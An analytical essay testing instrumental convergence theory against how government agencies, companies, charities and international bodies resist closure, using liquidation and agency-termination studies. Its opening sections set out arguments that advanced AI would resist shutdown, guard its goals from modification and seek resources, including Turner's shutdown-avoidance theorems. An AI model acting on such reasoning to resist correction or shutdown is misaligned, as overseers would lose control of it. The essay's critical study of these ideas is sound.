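# Do Human Institutions Behave as Instrumental Convergence Predicts?

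## The convergence argument and what it predicts about institutions

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and seeks an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a final one, as a person might seek money in order to travel. The claim comes from research on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, where it is a main reason for expecting very capable AI systems to seek power, whatever their designers built them to do. The reasoning is not specific to machines, so if it holds for agents in general, it should hold to some extent for government agencies, companies, charities, international bodies and states. These institutions have stated purposes, control resources and sometimes face closure, and there is a long record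 of how they have responded to that threat.

The argument goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) described several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that is present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Such systems would model and improve themselves, make their goals explicit, and come close to the rational behaviour that economists describe. They would also protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

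Omohundro's standard example is a robot built only to play chess, which Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, used to explain the drives one at a time. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. More computing power would improve its chess, so it has a reason to break into other machines. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, added that the robot would resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. Nobody gave the robot a desire to survive or to gain resources, but both follow from its goal of playing chess.

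Omohundro meant the argument to apply beyond AI. In the slides for *Minds Making Minds* (2011), he wrote "Nothing special about AI here" above a line that extends the drives to humans, corporations, animals and political groups. So it is fair to test the argument on institutions.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea and gave it its most quoted form in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). He argued that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would make an agent more likely to reach its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and inferred that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The five he listed are self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals as they are), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. Survival, stable goals and resources appear on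 both men's lists and are the easiest to look for in institutions. Better thinking and better technology are harder to use as a test, because an organisation that trains its staff and replaces its old computers may just be competent.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that takes willpower to resist. He pointed out that people have no drive to fill out a tax return, yet most have a reason to, since it averts trouble that would get in the way of their other aims. The difference matters for institutions because a reason to survive that comes from the mission goes away once the mission no longer needs the institution, whereas an urge to survive would remain. His own claim about survival is also milder than the chess robot example suggests. He says that agents that place no final value on survival would still care about it "to some degree", under a fairly wide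 range of conditions, provided that their goals extend some way into the future.

### From useful to pursued at any cost

The full argument for expecting dangerous power-seeking has four steps: survival and resources are useful for most goals, agents notice this, they act on it, and they do so to an extreme degree. People can easily accept the first step, which is close to common sense, and feel that they have accepted the other three.

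In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the argument, distinguishes two claims in Bostrom's sentence and adds a third that the case for catastrophe needs.

The weakest claim, which he calls Goal Realization, is that several things would make an agent's final goal more likely to be achieved, across a wide range of goals and situations. This can be true even if no agent pursues those things. For example, a larger endowment would help almost any charity, whether or not its trustees try to raise one.

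Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. To do so, an agent must notice that something would help it and then act on that, and it can fail at either step. Bostrom thought that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons, which is why he concentrated on hypothetical minds far more capable than any human. A committee may not see a closure coming, or may see it and fail to agree on a response. Agents may also not act because they usually care about more than one thing. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To predict that an agent will do something because it would help, we therefore need some assurance that the agent's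 other values won't prevent it.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the further claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue these things so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad observes that most people want to be paid, but many fewer would take great power if doing so seriously harmed others. Very few want control of the world, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

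Institutions mostly provide evidence about Goal Pursuit. Hardly anyone needs a historical record to believe that money is useful, and a charity campaigning hard against its own closure is little evidence about whether anything would try to take over the world. The record does bear indirectly on the catastrophic version, because it shows how far institutions go when they could gain more, and how much they harm everyone else in the process.

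### What Turner and colleagues proved

Goal Realization also has a mathematical counterpart in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which uses Markov decision processes. These are simplified worlds with a finite number of states, in which an agent chooses actions to move between states and collects a reward that depends on where it is. The list of rewards, one per state, represents the final goal. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible over time.

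They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measured it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible lists of rewards. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent permanently stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can look at two states and settle in the better one gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. Having a choice is therefore valuable even before the goal is known. In their small example world, shutdown is a state with no way out, so it scores 1/2, while a position from which the agent can settle in either of two states scores 2/3.

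The central result compares two actions. Suppose the futures one action opens up contain a copy of the futures the other opens up, meaning that relabelling some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. Suppose too that the agent cannot reach either set by another route. Then for most goals, the action that leads to the larger set is at least as good. The proof takes any goal under which the smaller set is better and swaps the rewards of that set's states with the rewards of their copies in the larger set, which produces a goal under which the larger set is better. Every goal that favours fewer options is therefore matched with one that favours more, and some goals that favour more options are left unmatched. Because shutdown leaves an agent with about as few options as possible, Turner and colleagues could show that in many worlds where shutdown is possible, avoiding it is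 optimal for most goals.

A simplified case shows the same thing with almost no mathematics. Suppose an institution can end up running a large general programme, running a small specialised one, or shut down. It can reach either programme only by staying in operation. If we know nothing about its goal, we have no reason to think any one outcome is more likely than the others to be the one it values most, so each gets a probability of one in three. The probability that its goal favours staying in operation is therefore two in three. With nine possible programmes instead of two, it would be nine in ten.

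Two cautions apply when extending this argument to institutions. First, one goal in three still favours shutdown, and founders do not choose missions at random. If a parliament sets up an inquiry into a single rail accident, the inquiry best fulfils its mission by publishing a report and closing, even though most other goals would favour staying open. Second, two in three is the share of goals that favour survival. It does not measure how strongly any of them favours it, or how much an agent with one of those goals should give up to survive. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on why AI systems might treat human override as a cost, concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction", and the same is true for institutions.

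The theorem also concerns optimal policies, and no real institution behaves optimally. Turner and Tadepalli later showed that similar tendencies hold for a much wider range of decision procedures, roughly those that can be directed at a different outcome by changing a setting (*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, 2022). How much these results show about actual agents is disputed. Thorstad, Gallow (*Instrumental Divergence*) and Tarsney (*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, 2025) all argue that they show less than many people assume.

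### Three predictions

An institution has no wants apart from those of the people who run it and the people it answers to, so we have to treat its stated mission as its final goal, which is a significant simplification. The argument then yields three predictions. We should decide beforehand what would count as evidence for each, because almost anything an institution does can look like self-interest to someone who already expects it.

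The self-preservation prediction is that institutions will act to avoid closure when continuing serves their goals better than closing. Suppose an agency is threatened with closure while it has unfinished work that no other body is ready to do. If its managers lobby, find new funders or go to court, that supports the prediction, and more strongly if they fight harder when closure would do more harm to the mission. If they could resist but don't try, that counts against it. An institution's age alone is very weak evidence, because it may have lasted a century without anyone trying to close it.

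The convergence argument predicts that institutions will seek more resources, such as money, staff, territory or power, than their present task requires. A hospital that accumulates land and cash it has no present use for is evidence for this prediction, while one that asks for more nurses because it has more patients is not evidence either way. The clearest evidence against the prediction is a voluntary limit, meaning a restriction an institution places on its own resources or power when it could have had more.

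Bostrom thought that unlimited acquisition would make sense for a superintelligence that had no rivals and could expand easily. In his example, even an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips might go on gathering resources to keep checking its count, as long as this sacrificed nothing it cared about and it had no better use for its time. But he added that agents that can't expand easily may not find further expansion worthwhile, and that the same may hold for agents competing with others of similar power. Almost every institution is in that position. Grants come with conditions, new staff need managers, and new territory has neighbours. A charity's refusal of a grant with onerous conditions is therefore weak evidence against convergence, while refusing unconditional money it could have put to good use would be much stronger evidence.

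The goal-preservation argument predicts that institutions will resist changes to their final goals. It does not cover changes of method. Bostrom expected agents to revise their subgoals routinely as they learn, so a road-safety body that moves from driver education to redesigning junctions is consistent with his account. Evidence for the prediction includes founders writing a purpose into a charter that later boards cannot easily amend, and trustees refusing a donor's attempt to redirect the work. Mission drift, a gradual move away from the original goal, is evidence against it, at least when nobody forced the change.

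The qualification about force comes from the theory itself. Omohundro expected a system to accept altered goals when refusing would serve its existing goals even worse. A system that had become very poor might take payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would accept changes to its goals if that let it keep some of them and avoid destruction. Bostrom added cases in which other parties can see an agent's goals and will deal with it only if it changes them. An institution that gives up part of its mission to stay solvent may therefore be acting as the argument predicts.

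Goal succession, the adoption of a new goal once the old one is reached or has lost its point, is harder to score. At that stage the old mission gives the institution no reason to resist a new one, but also no reason to keep going in order to adopt it. Bostrom considered goal-content integrity more fundamental, in a sense, than survival, because software can move to new hardware or copy itself exactly, and if the copies share its goals, the loss of the original need not matter much. The institutional equivalent is a merger in which the name and offices disappear but another organization continues the mission. An institution that gives up an unfinished mission that still has a point in order to keep its name and offices has reversed that priority, and only duress of the kind Omohundro described would make this consistent with the argument.

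### The closure test

On this reading, convergence is a conditional thesis. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of one language model at different stages of its training, frames it the same way. For survival, let C be the mission's expected gain if the institution continues. Let H be its expected gain if the institution closes and hands on its assets, whether to a successor, to other organisations with the same aim, or to its owners. Both must be measured in the same units, such as lives saved, hectares protected or dollars returned. The argument predicts resistance to closure only when C is greater than H, and then only an effort worth at most C − H.

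Suppose C is 10 and H is 2. Closure would reduce the mission's work by 8 units, so it is worth giving up as many as 8 to prevent it. A campaign that is sure to succeed and uses up 3 units leaves the mission with 7, which is better than the 2 it would have after closure. A campaign that uses up 9 leaves it with 1, so the institution should close even though its work is valuable. The limit is lower when success is uncertain. With an even chance of success, the campaign is worth at most 4 units, because half the time the institution uses up that work and closes anyway.

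Now suppose C is 10 and H is 14. The institution's staff can truthfully say that it still does 10 units of good, but closing would do 4 more. The argument therefore predicts that the institution won't resist closing. Taken literally, it also predicts that the institution will start to close without any outside threat, even if the process loses up to 4 units of good. If the institution instead fights to stay open, it puts its survival ahead of its mission, and the argument can't explain why. The explanation might be the interests of its staff, or selection, the process by which institutions that happen to seek survival or growth outlast the others.

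| | The institution resists closure | The institution closes without a fight |
|---|---|---|
| C greater than H | Fits the prediction, if the effort stays within C − H | Counts against it, if resistance was affordable |
| H greater than C | Survival at the mission's expense, which the argument does not predict | Fits the prediction |

So the convergence argument itself predicts closure in some ordinary circumstances, such as when an institution has reached its goal. C then falls to zero or nearly zero. If the remaining money could still serve the purpose behind the mission, H is larger and the institution should close. If not, C and H tie at zero, and there is still no reason to spend anything on staying open. The exception is a success that needs guarding, such as the elimination of a disease that could return. But Bostrom's example of an AI that endlessly rechecks its paperclip count shows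 how far an institution could stretch that justification.

The existence of a better successor can also remove the reason for self-preservation. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* bases the case for self-preservation on the assumption that an advanced AI will probably be the best entity to achieve its goals. That may be right for a superintelligence, but it is often false for a small charity working alongside a larger, more efficient one with the same aim. In that case, the same reasoning favours handing the work over to the larger charity.

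Doubt about whether a successor will stay faithful to the mission lowers H. Omohundro noted that a system can protect its goals by making copies or proxies that carry them on, but that it will usually still want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment than of theirs. If a successor would achieve 14 for the mission but has only a 60% chance of staying faithful to it (and would otherwise achieve nothing), H is 8.4, and an institution with a C of 10 should carry on. The handover becomes worthwhile only when the chance of faithfulness passes about 71%. When a board decides to carry on, it is hard for an outsider to tell whether it honestly doubts its successor or wants to keep its seats.

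Survival can also require giving up more than it protects, as with the campaign that used up 9 units to protect a difference of 8. The sacrifice may be a change of mission rather than money. Suppose a funder offers to rescue the institution with a C of 10 and an H of 2, on condition that it takes on a different mission under which its original purpose would gain only 6. The institution should bargain, since its original purpose would gain 4 less under the new mission. If closure is the only alternative, it should accept, because 6 is more than 2. If its H were 14, it should turn the money down and close.

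Nobody observes C or H directly, and the people best placed to estimate them are usually paid by the institution. Outsiders must rely on rougher signs, such as whether the goal is already met, whether a capable body is ready to take over, and where the assets would go. These signs separate types of institution to some degree. A grant-making foundation can pass its whole endowment to others who share its purpose, so H can be high. A government agency usually cannot take its budget with it, so H may be close to zero unless another department picks up the work. A company run purely for its owners' profit is the closest to having both quantities in dollars. C is the value of the business as a going concern, and H is what a sale of its parts would fetch. When H is larger, the argument predicts that the company will liquidate. States should resist dissolution hardest, since few of them could expect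 whoever took over their territory to keep pursuing their aims, though a union with a friendly neighbour might be an exception.

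## Whose interest keeps an institution going: mission, staff or selection

The closure test assumes that someone compares what the mission gains if the institution continues (C) with what it gains if the institution closes (H). The people who make that comparison often disagree, and their salaries may depend on the answer. So before we can use the test, we need to know in what sense an institution has goals.

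The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit made an influential argument that groups can be agents in their book *Group Agency* (2011), which *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises. On their account, an agent needs beliefs about how things are, desires or goals about how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on those goals in light of those beliefs. A housing charity could meet these conditions if it has an agreed view of local need, a commitment to reducing that need, and procedures that turn the two into decisions about what to build. List and Pettit count companies, trade unions, governments, political parties, churches and universities as group agents.

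In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues that if we can't explain something's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents, and some scholars of international relations do the same with states. He uses this argument to answer the objection that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is shorthand for what its managers and shareholders intend. He also suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's model of a self-interested agent better than any human does. Pedestrians on a street aren't a group agent, because treating them as one explains nothing. Workers on strike aren't one either, because they act together but remain separate agents. Members of a group agent can disagree deeply about its aims, as long as treating it as an agent is still necessary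 to explain what it does overall.

A group's judgments can also differ from those of its members. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines a political party that decides by majority vote on taxes in March, defence in June and other spending in September. Three members vote as follows.

| | Raise taxes? | Raise defence spending? | Raise other spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | No | Yes | No, cut it |
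| Member B | No | No, cut it | Yes |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

If the party won't borrow, each member's budget is consistent. A pays for defence by cutting other spending, B does the reverse, and C raises taxes to pay for both. But the party has promised to spend more on everything without raising taxes, a combination none of them supports. Pettit concludes that a group can follow its members' views on every question or keep its own positions consistent, but can't be sure of doing both. He expects groups with a shared purpose to choose consistency, usually by letting earlier decisions bind later ones, because a party that contradicts itself becomes a laughing stock and can't pursue its purpose effectively. As a result, the party will sometimes adopt a position that most of its members reject.

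The same problem can arise when a charity decides whether to close. Suppose three trustees agree that it should close only if its work is finished and another body could make good use of its money. One thinks the work is finished but sees no suitable recipient. Another sees a suitable recipient but thinks the work is unfinished. The third thinks both conditions hold. If they vote directly on closing, the charity stays open by two votes to one. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two to one and the charity closes. The outcome depends on how the chair frames the vote. A trustee who foresees this could also vote insincerely, for example by denying that the work is finished to keep the charity open.

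Not everyone thinks such cases reveal a group mind. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests the idea empirically and finds no gap between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. Its explanation is that people expect less rationality from majority voting than from a single person, which would make the problem one of institutional design. We can test the convergence argument without settling this, as long as an institution's mission helps to predict its behaviour. But the trustees' case shows that the prediction can fail even when every trustee is reasoning well.

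### Three explanations of survival-seeking

If an institution fights to stay open, the mission explanation is that its leaders believe the mission still needs it. This is the mechanism in the convergence argument.

The staff explanation is that an institution keeps going because its employees are protecting their jobs and status. They may also believe in the mission, and may not know which motive is driving them. This still seems to be instrumental convergence, since a salary helps with almost any personal goal, but the goals are the employees' own. It therefore supports the widely accepted claim that people seek money and security, but doesn't show that a mission gives an institution a reason to survive.

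The selection explanation doesn't require anyone to have reasoned about survival. It draws on organisational ecology, which the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman did much to establish in the 1970s and 1980s. *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (Singh and Lumsden, 1990) describes the classical form of the theory, in which organisations change little once they exist, so a population of organisations changes mostly because some die and others start.

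Hannan and Freeman argued that modern societies favour organisations that are reliable and can account for what they do. To be reliable, an organisation has to reproduce much the same structure from day to day. It gets better at this with age, as its staff learn their roles and outsiders get used to dealing with it, but the same process makes it harder to change. Older organisations should therefore be more rigid and less likely to die. In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) later proved a formal version of the claim about rigidity, which is that median inertia in a closed population rises over time.

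Inertia is different from seeking survival, since a rigid organisation may last for decades without anyone trying to save it. But the same logic applies if institutions differ in how hard they resist closure. Imagine 100 new charities. Half fight every threat and have a hazard rate of 2%, meaning each has a 2% chance of ending within a year. The other half don't fight, and their hazard rate is 20%. The average hazard rate is 11% in the first year. After ten years, about 41 of the fighters and 5 of the others remain, and the average has fallen to about 4%. Almost nine in ten of the surviving charities are then fighters, even though no charity has changed its behaviour.

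Singh and Lumsden raise a similar problem about age. Most of the evidence they reviewed showed death rates falling as organisations get older, but that could happen because organisations differ from the start and the frail ones die first. Hannan tried to allow for such hidden differences and still found that death rates fell with age, so the differences may not fully explain the decline.

### How to tell them apart

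When C is greater than H, leaders will resist closure whether they care about the mission or their jobs. A charity that campaigns to stay open while its work is unfinished therefore fits the self-preservation prediction, but we can't infer its leaders' motive from the campaign.

To separate the mission and staff explanations, we need cases where closure would affect the mission and the staff differently. If closure would help the mission but hurt the staff, leaders who follow the mission will close the institution and leaders who protect their jobs will resist. In the reverse case, where the mission still requires the institution but its director would profit from closing it, we can check whether she fights closure. We can also compare institutions with similar values of C and H whose leaders have different personal stakes. If those stakes predict which institutions close, that supports the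 staff explanation.

Selection leaves a different pattern because it changes the mix of institutions, not how any one of them behaves. If it were the whole explanation, an institution's willingness to fight for survival would stay the same when its mission was complete or its director got a new contract. Young institutions would vary widely in how hard they fight, and the passive ones would gradually disappear. To see this, a researcher would have to follow every institution founded in a given period, including those that closed. If a passive institution starts to resist when its mission is at risk, or a combative one stops when its director gets a generous payoff, selection can't be the only cause.

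### Companies that close while they can still pay their debts

Voluntary liquidations are an unusually good test. In a voluntary liquidation, a company sells all its assets, pays its debts, gives the remaining money to its shareholders and ceases to exist. *Exercising real options* (Eliasson, Gao and Song, 2002) notes that most companies that do this are financially healthy and close because they are worth more to shareholders that way. In such companies H is greater than C, so the convergence argument predicts closure, but the managers stand to lose their jobs.

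Suppose a company is worth $80 million as a going concern, but its assets would sell for $100 million after debts. Closing it would gain the owners $20 million but cost the chief executive $1 million in lost pay and status. If she owns 10% of the shares, she receives $2 million of the gain and ends up $1 million ahead. If she owns 1%, she receives $200,000 and ends up $800,000 behind. She breaks even at 5%. Her shareholding wouldn't affect her decision if she cared only about the owners' interests, but if she also cares about her own, voluntary liquidations should be more common where managers own a lot of stock.

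Mehran, Nogler and Schwartz (1998), in *CEO incentive plans and corporate liquidation policy*, studied how insiders' shareholdings and stock options affected 30 decisions by industrial firms to liquidate voluntarily between 1975 and 1986. They found that chief executives' incentive plans influenced the decision, and that liquidation increased shareholder value. Firms that granted their chief executives more stock options, which let an executive buy shares later at a price fixed in advance, were more likely to liquidate. Liquidation was also more likely at firms with more outside directors, a low share price relative to the book value of their assets, or outsiders trying to gain control.

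Mehran and colleagues also found that few of the executives went on to comparable jobs, so closing did put their careers at risk. Even so, at least 41% of the chief executives who downsized were better off because of the liquidation. The figure doesn't show whether the others gained or lost. If any of them knowingly closed their company at a personal loss, that would be evidence for the mission explanation, unless their board or a bidder gave them little choice.

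Fleming and Moon (1995), in *Preserving firm value through exit*, compared firms that liquidated voluntarily with firms that did not. Those that liquidated used their assets poorly and had a low market value relative to book value. They also had high inside ownership, faced takeover pressure and carried little debt. Fleming and Moon conclude that financial factors determine whether liquidation would pay, while organisational factors determine whether managers choose it. In the closure test, H can therefore exceed C without the company closing, because the managers also need a reason of their own to close it.

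A takeover threat can provide that reason. If a bidder is likely to replace the chief executive anyway, she loses little by closing the company first, and even a small shareholding may make it worthwhile. But a bid also gives the board information about what the assets are worth, so a board that cared only about its shareholders might close the company too. Takeover pressure is therefore weaker evidence for the staff explanation than share ownership is.

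Fleming and Moon's work is also relevant to what makes H large. Many of the assets went to other firms in the same industry, and shareholders earned significantly more in those cases than when the buyers came from other industries. For a company run for profit, a competitor that can use its factories well serves as a capable successor.

### Paying managers to close

Share ownership is an imperfect test of motive because it also brings power. A founder with 30% of the shares gains more from liquidation than a hired manager does, but can also more easily push the decision through. Pay contracts are a cleaner test, since an option gives its holder no votes until she exercises it.

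Inderst and Mueller (2005), in *Incentives for CEOs to Exit*, worked out in theory why options should have this effect. In their model, as in the closure test, the owners should keep the company going only if its expected value under the current strategy is at least what they would get by changing course, for example by liquidating. But only the chief executive knows how well the strategy is likely to do, and she would lose her job if she admitted it was a bad one. The owners therefore have to offer her severance pay worth at least as much as she expects to earn by staying.

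Suppose the company's assets would sell for $100 million, and she privately thinks that if it continues, it is equally likely to end up worth $50 million or $110 million. If she would get 5% of its eventual value for staying, she expects $4 million and will want at least that much in severance to admit that the company should close. If she would instead get options that pay 10% of any value above $100 million, she expects only $500,000, so a much smaller severance payment is enough. The options give her less reason to continue a poor strategy, but they still reward a good one, since either contract would pay her $10 million if the company reached $200 million.

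Inderst and Mueller also give examples of the reluctance that such contracts are meant to overcome. The economist Michael Jensen wrote that managers often find it hard to begin a shutdown even after they admit that one is necessary. Another economist, Kevin Murphy, thought that chief executives dismiss closure too easily for fear of "managing themselves out of a job". By contrast, executives at General Dynamics, the American defence contractor, sold off many of its businesses in the 1990s. According to a study of that partial liquidation, their incentive plans were large enough to make them sell even when they lost their own positions as a result.

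Newer evidence comes from *Choosing To Fail* (Anderson, Calomiris and Rhee, 2026), a study of bank closures during and after the Panic of 1893, an American banking crisis. Shareholders in California's state banks had unlimited liability for the banks' debts, while those in national banks had double liability, so they could lose their investment and roughly the same amount again. Anderson and colleagues linked the state banks' presidents to census records and used examiners' reports to identify the national banks' owners.

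Among the state banks, the usual measures of financial condition predicted which ones had to liquidate, but not which ones closed voluntarily. Managers' liability, their personal wealth and local economic risk explained the voluntary closures. Among the national banks, where managers had less to lose, personal exposure mattered less. In this case, self-interest made managers close their banks sooner, while an orderly wind-up was still possible. Founders could choose between a state and a national charter, and cautious people may have chosen differently from bold ones, so the comparison is not an experiment. It still strengthens the case that personal incentives matter, because it comes from a different century and industry, and the incentive was a threat to managers' wealth rather than a bonus.

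### What the liquidation studies can't settle

Together, these results favour the staff explanation over the mission explanation, at least for what prompts a company to close. If only owners' interests mattered, managers' shareholdings, options and liabilities should have added little to predictions of closure once researchers had accounted for the value of the business and of its assets. But researchers estimate both values imperfectly, and the expectation of closure may itself create the incentives. A board that already expects to liquidate may grant options to get its chief executive's cooperation, and a manager who privately expects a liquidation has a reason to hold on to her shares.

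A company may also have a good reason to stay open when its assets would fetch more than the business is worth today. Closing is irreversible, but if the owners wait, they can still benefit from a recovery, or liquidate later if none comes. Eliasson and colleagues treat the right to liquidate as an option and derive a rule for when to use it. If the sale price of the assets stays constant, the owners should liquidate when the value of the business falls to 2r/(σ² + 2r) of that price, where r is the interest rate and σ² is the yearly variance in the growth of the company's profits.

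With an interest rate of 5% and profits that typically vary by 20% a year, the threshold is about 71%. The company in the earlier example is worth $80 million, or 80% of the $100 million its assets would fetch, so it should stay open. If profits vary by 40% a year, the threshold falls to about 38%. C should therefore include the value of being able to close later. An outsider who leaves this out will sometimes think managers are just protecting their jobs when they have good reason to wait. Eliasson and colleagues tested the rule on 19 American liquidations from 1990 to 2000 and found the predicted effect of variable profits but no clear effect of interest rates. Since every company in the sample had liquidated, the test can't show why others stayed open.

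Small samples also make the details unreliable. If half of 30 companies have some feature, the true proportion among all similar companies could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 68%. The studies disagree about boards and debt. Erwin, in *Live or let die?*, compared 61 voluntary liquidations completed between 1976 and 1991 with other firms in the same industries. She too found underused assets and high share ownership by board members. But insiders and founding families dominated the boards of her liquidating firms, whereas Mehran and colleagues found more outside directors. Her firms also did not differ from their peers in debt, whereas Fleming and Moon's did. The finding about ownership is therefore more secure than those about boards or debt. Even so, the studies probably don't confirm it fully independently, because they cover overlapping years in one country and are likely to share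 some companies.

A larger gap is that nobody knows how many companies should have closed and didn't. Studies of this type compare the companies that liquidated with a selection of those that carried on. They can show that high managerial ownership makes liquidation more likely, but not how often managers with little stock keep a company going at its owners' expense. Whether thirty decisions to liquidate in twelve years is a good record depends on whether only forty firms were worth more closed, or hundreds.

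The studies don't test selection directly either, since that would mean following whole populations of companies from their founding. But they do suggest one way selection and self-interest could work together. If companies whose managers own a lot of stock are the ones that close when they should, the remaining companies will increasingly be those whose managers have little to gain from closing.

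Charities and public agencies are in that position from the start. The director of a charity can't own 10% of what its mission would gain from a merger, and a civil servant who abolishes her own department gets no share of the savings. Unless they are offered generous severance or a good job at the successor, their personal interests favour keeping the institution open. If the staff explanation is right, these institutions should resist closure more than companies do when H is greater than C.

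## How long agencies, companies, international bodies and states last

Public agencies in the United States seem to last longer than companies, as we might expect if they resist closure harder. In an average year, about 4% of the federal agencies founded since 1946 ended, compared with about 7% of companies listed on the stock market. But both figures depend heavily on what researchers count as an ending. For instance, a company that sells itself to a competitor usually counts as having ended, even if its factories keep running and its owners were happy to sell.

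### American government agencies

Political scientists used to assume that government agencies hardly ever close. One of them, Herbert Kaufman, tested this in his 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* by checking which of the federal agencies that existed in 1923 were still there in 1973. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) reports that he found 15% were gone. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found a much higher share among 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and listed from the US government's official directory, 251 of which had ended by the close of 1997. The paper gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%.

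Much of the gap probably comes from how Kaufman chose his agencies. He compared two years half a century apart, so an agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 never entered his data. Lewis adds that Kaufman looked only at agencies inside the executive departments, which may be less likely to be closed than independent ones. Boin and colleagues point out that most of the agencies he studied carried out core functions of the state, which governments have less reason to abandon. Kaufman acknowledged that his selection leaned heavily towards continuity.

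Boin and colleagues traced all 63 federal New Deal organisations that began during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, between 1933 and 1936, and found that only 16 still existed in 2007. Just over half had lasted twelve years or less. Those had all gone by 1948, so comparing the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973 would have missed them.

Lewis describes Kaufman's result as 27 agencies ended out of 421, which is 6% rather than 15%. The two percentages are consistent if 421 is the number of agencies that existed in either year and 15% is the share of 1923 agencies that ended. That would put the 1923 total at about 180, which is plausible.

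To compare studies of different lengths, we can convert their results into yearly hazard rates. Lewis's data contain 251 endings in 6,550 agency-years (one agency existing for one year is one agency-year), a hazard rate of 3.8%. Kaufman's agencies lost 15% of their number in fifty years, a hazard rate of about 0.3%, less than a tenth of Lewis's. The New Deal agencies had 47 endings in 1,854 agency-years, a rate of 2.5%.

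*Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) reviewed twelve studies of agency survival and calculated a yearly percentage by dividing the share of agencies that ended by the length of the study. For Lewis's agencies this gives 1.2%, which is much too low as a hazard rate because the calculation counts every agency as if it had existed since 1946 and could still close after it had closed.

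### Why the risk peaks early

An average hazard rate doesn't show how the risk of closure changes with age. The economist Anthony Downs thought that a bureau becomes steadily safer as it ages because it builds up supporters who depend on it. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed instead that the risk should start near zero, rise, and then fall. Politicians who create an agency don't know how competent or loyal it will be, and they learn mostly from rare events such as scandals and disasters. Because closing an agency is expensive and almost impossible to reverse, they wait for strong evidence against it. The risk rises as some agencies fail badly, then falls because politicians have closed many of the worst ones and seen enough of the rest to trust them.

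Carpenter and Lewis tested this on Lewis's data after removing agencies that Congress or the president had always meant to be temporary. Of the remaining 398, 227 (57%) had ended. The risk of ending peaked at about five years and then declined, although in some of their statistical models the peak came as late as twelve. The risk rose again at 28 years, but this may be noise, since few agencies in the data were that old. They found that agencies were less likely to close when the government was running a large deficit. This makes sense if closing an agency costs money in the short run, but is odd if politicians close agencies to save money.

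If this account is right, old agencies are safer partly because politicians have already closed the bad ones. An agency might survive that process by doing its job, without ever having to defend itself.

Lewis also found that an agency's hazard rate was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The rate was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the White House. Agencies created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, presumably because only Congress could abolish them. But hostile successors can't be the whole explanation, because Boin and colleagues found that 83% of the New Deal agencies that ended were abolished by Democratic presidents and Congresses, the same party that had founded them.

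### What counts as the end of an agency

Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government eliminated it along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. An agency that only changed its name, or that moved intact into a larger body, counted as surviving.

After a government closes an agency, the work usually goes elsewhere, because governments rarely stop doing something once the law requires it. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining duties. Congress closed the Bureau of Mines in the same year, but most of the Bureau's functions ended, and more than 1,200 employees lost their jobs. A simple count of terminations would treat the two alike, although the Bureau's mission was damaged much more than the Commission's.

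Other researchers define an organisation's death differently. Kuipers and colleagues arranged the twelve studies by how broadly they define it. The narrowest definitions include only outright abolition, or abolition plus mergers and splits, while the broadest can include a change of name. Under the broadest definition, the Dutch air traffic security service died in 1998, when the government renamed it an air traffic control service.

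The choice of definition seems to affect the results. In four of the five studies with the narrowest definitions, between 37% and 49% of agencies ended. In the fifth, the New Deal study, 75% ended, but that study followed its agencies for more than seventy years. In the studies with broader definitions, between 57% and 72% ended. The studies also cover different periods and kinds of agency, so we can't attribute the whole difference to definitions.

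### International bodies

International organisations also die more often than scholars of international relations have tended to assume. The widest count covers 561 organisations, each founded by at least three states between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) no longer existed, and those had lasted 23 years on average.

The 23-year average leaves out every organisation that is still operating. Of the 24 founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015, when each was more than 115 years old. A typical international body will therefore last longer than 23 years, but nobody can say how much longer until more have ended.

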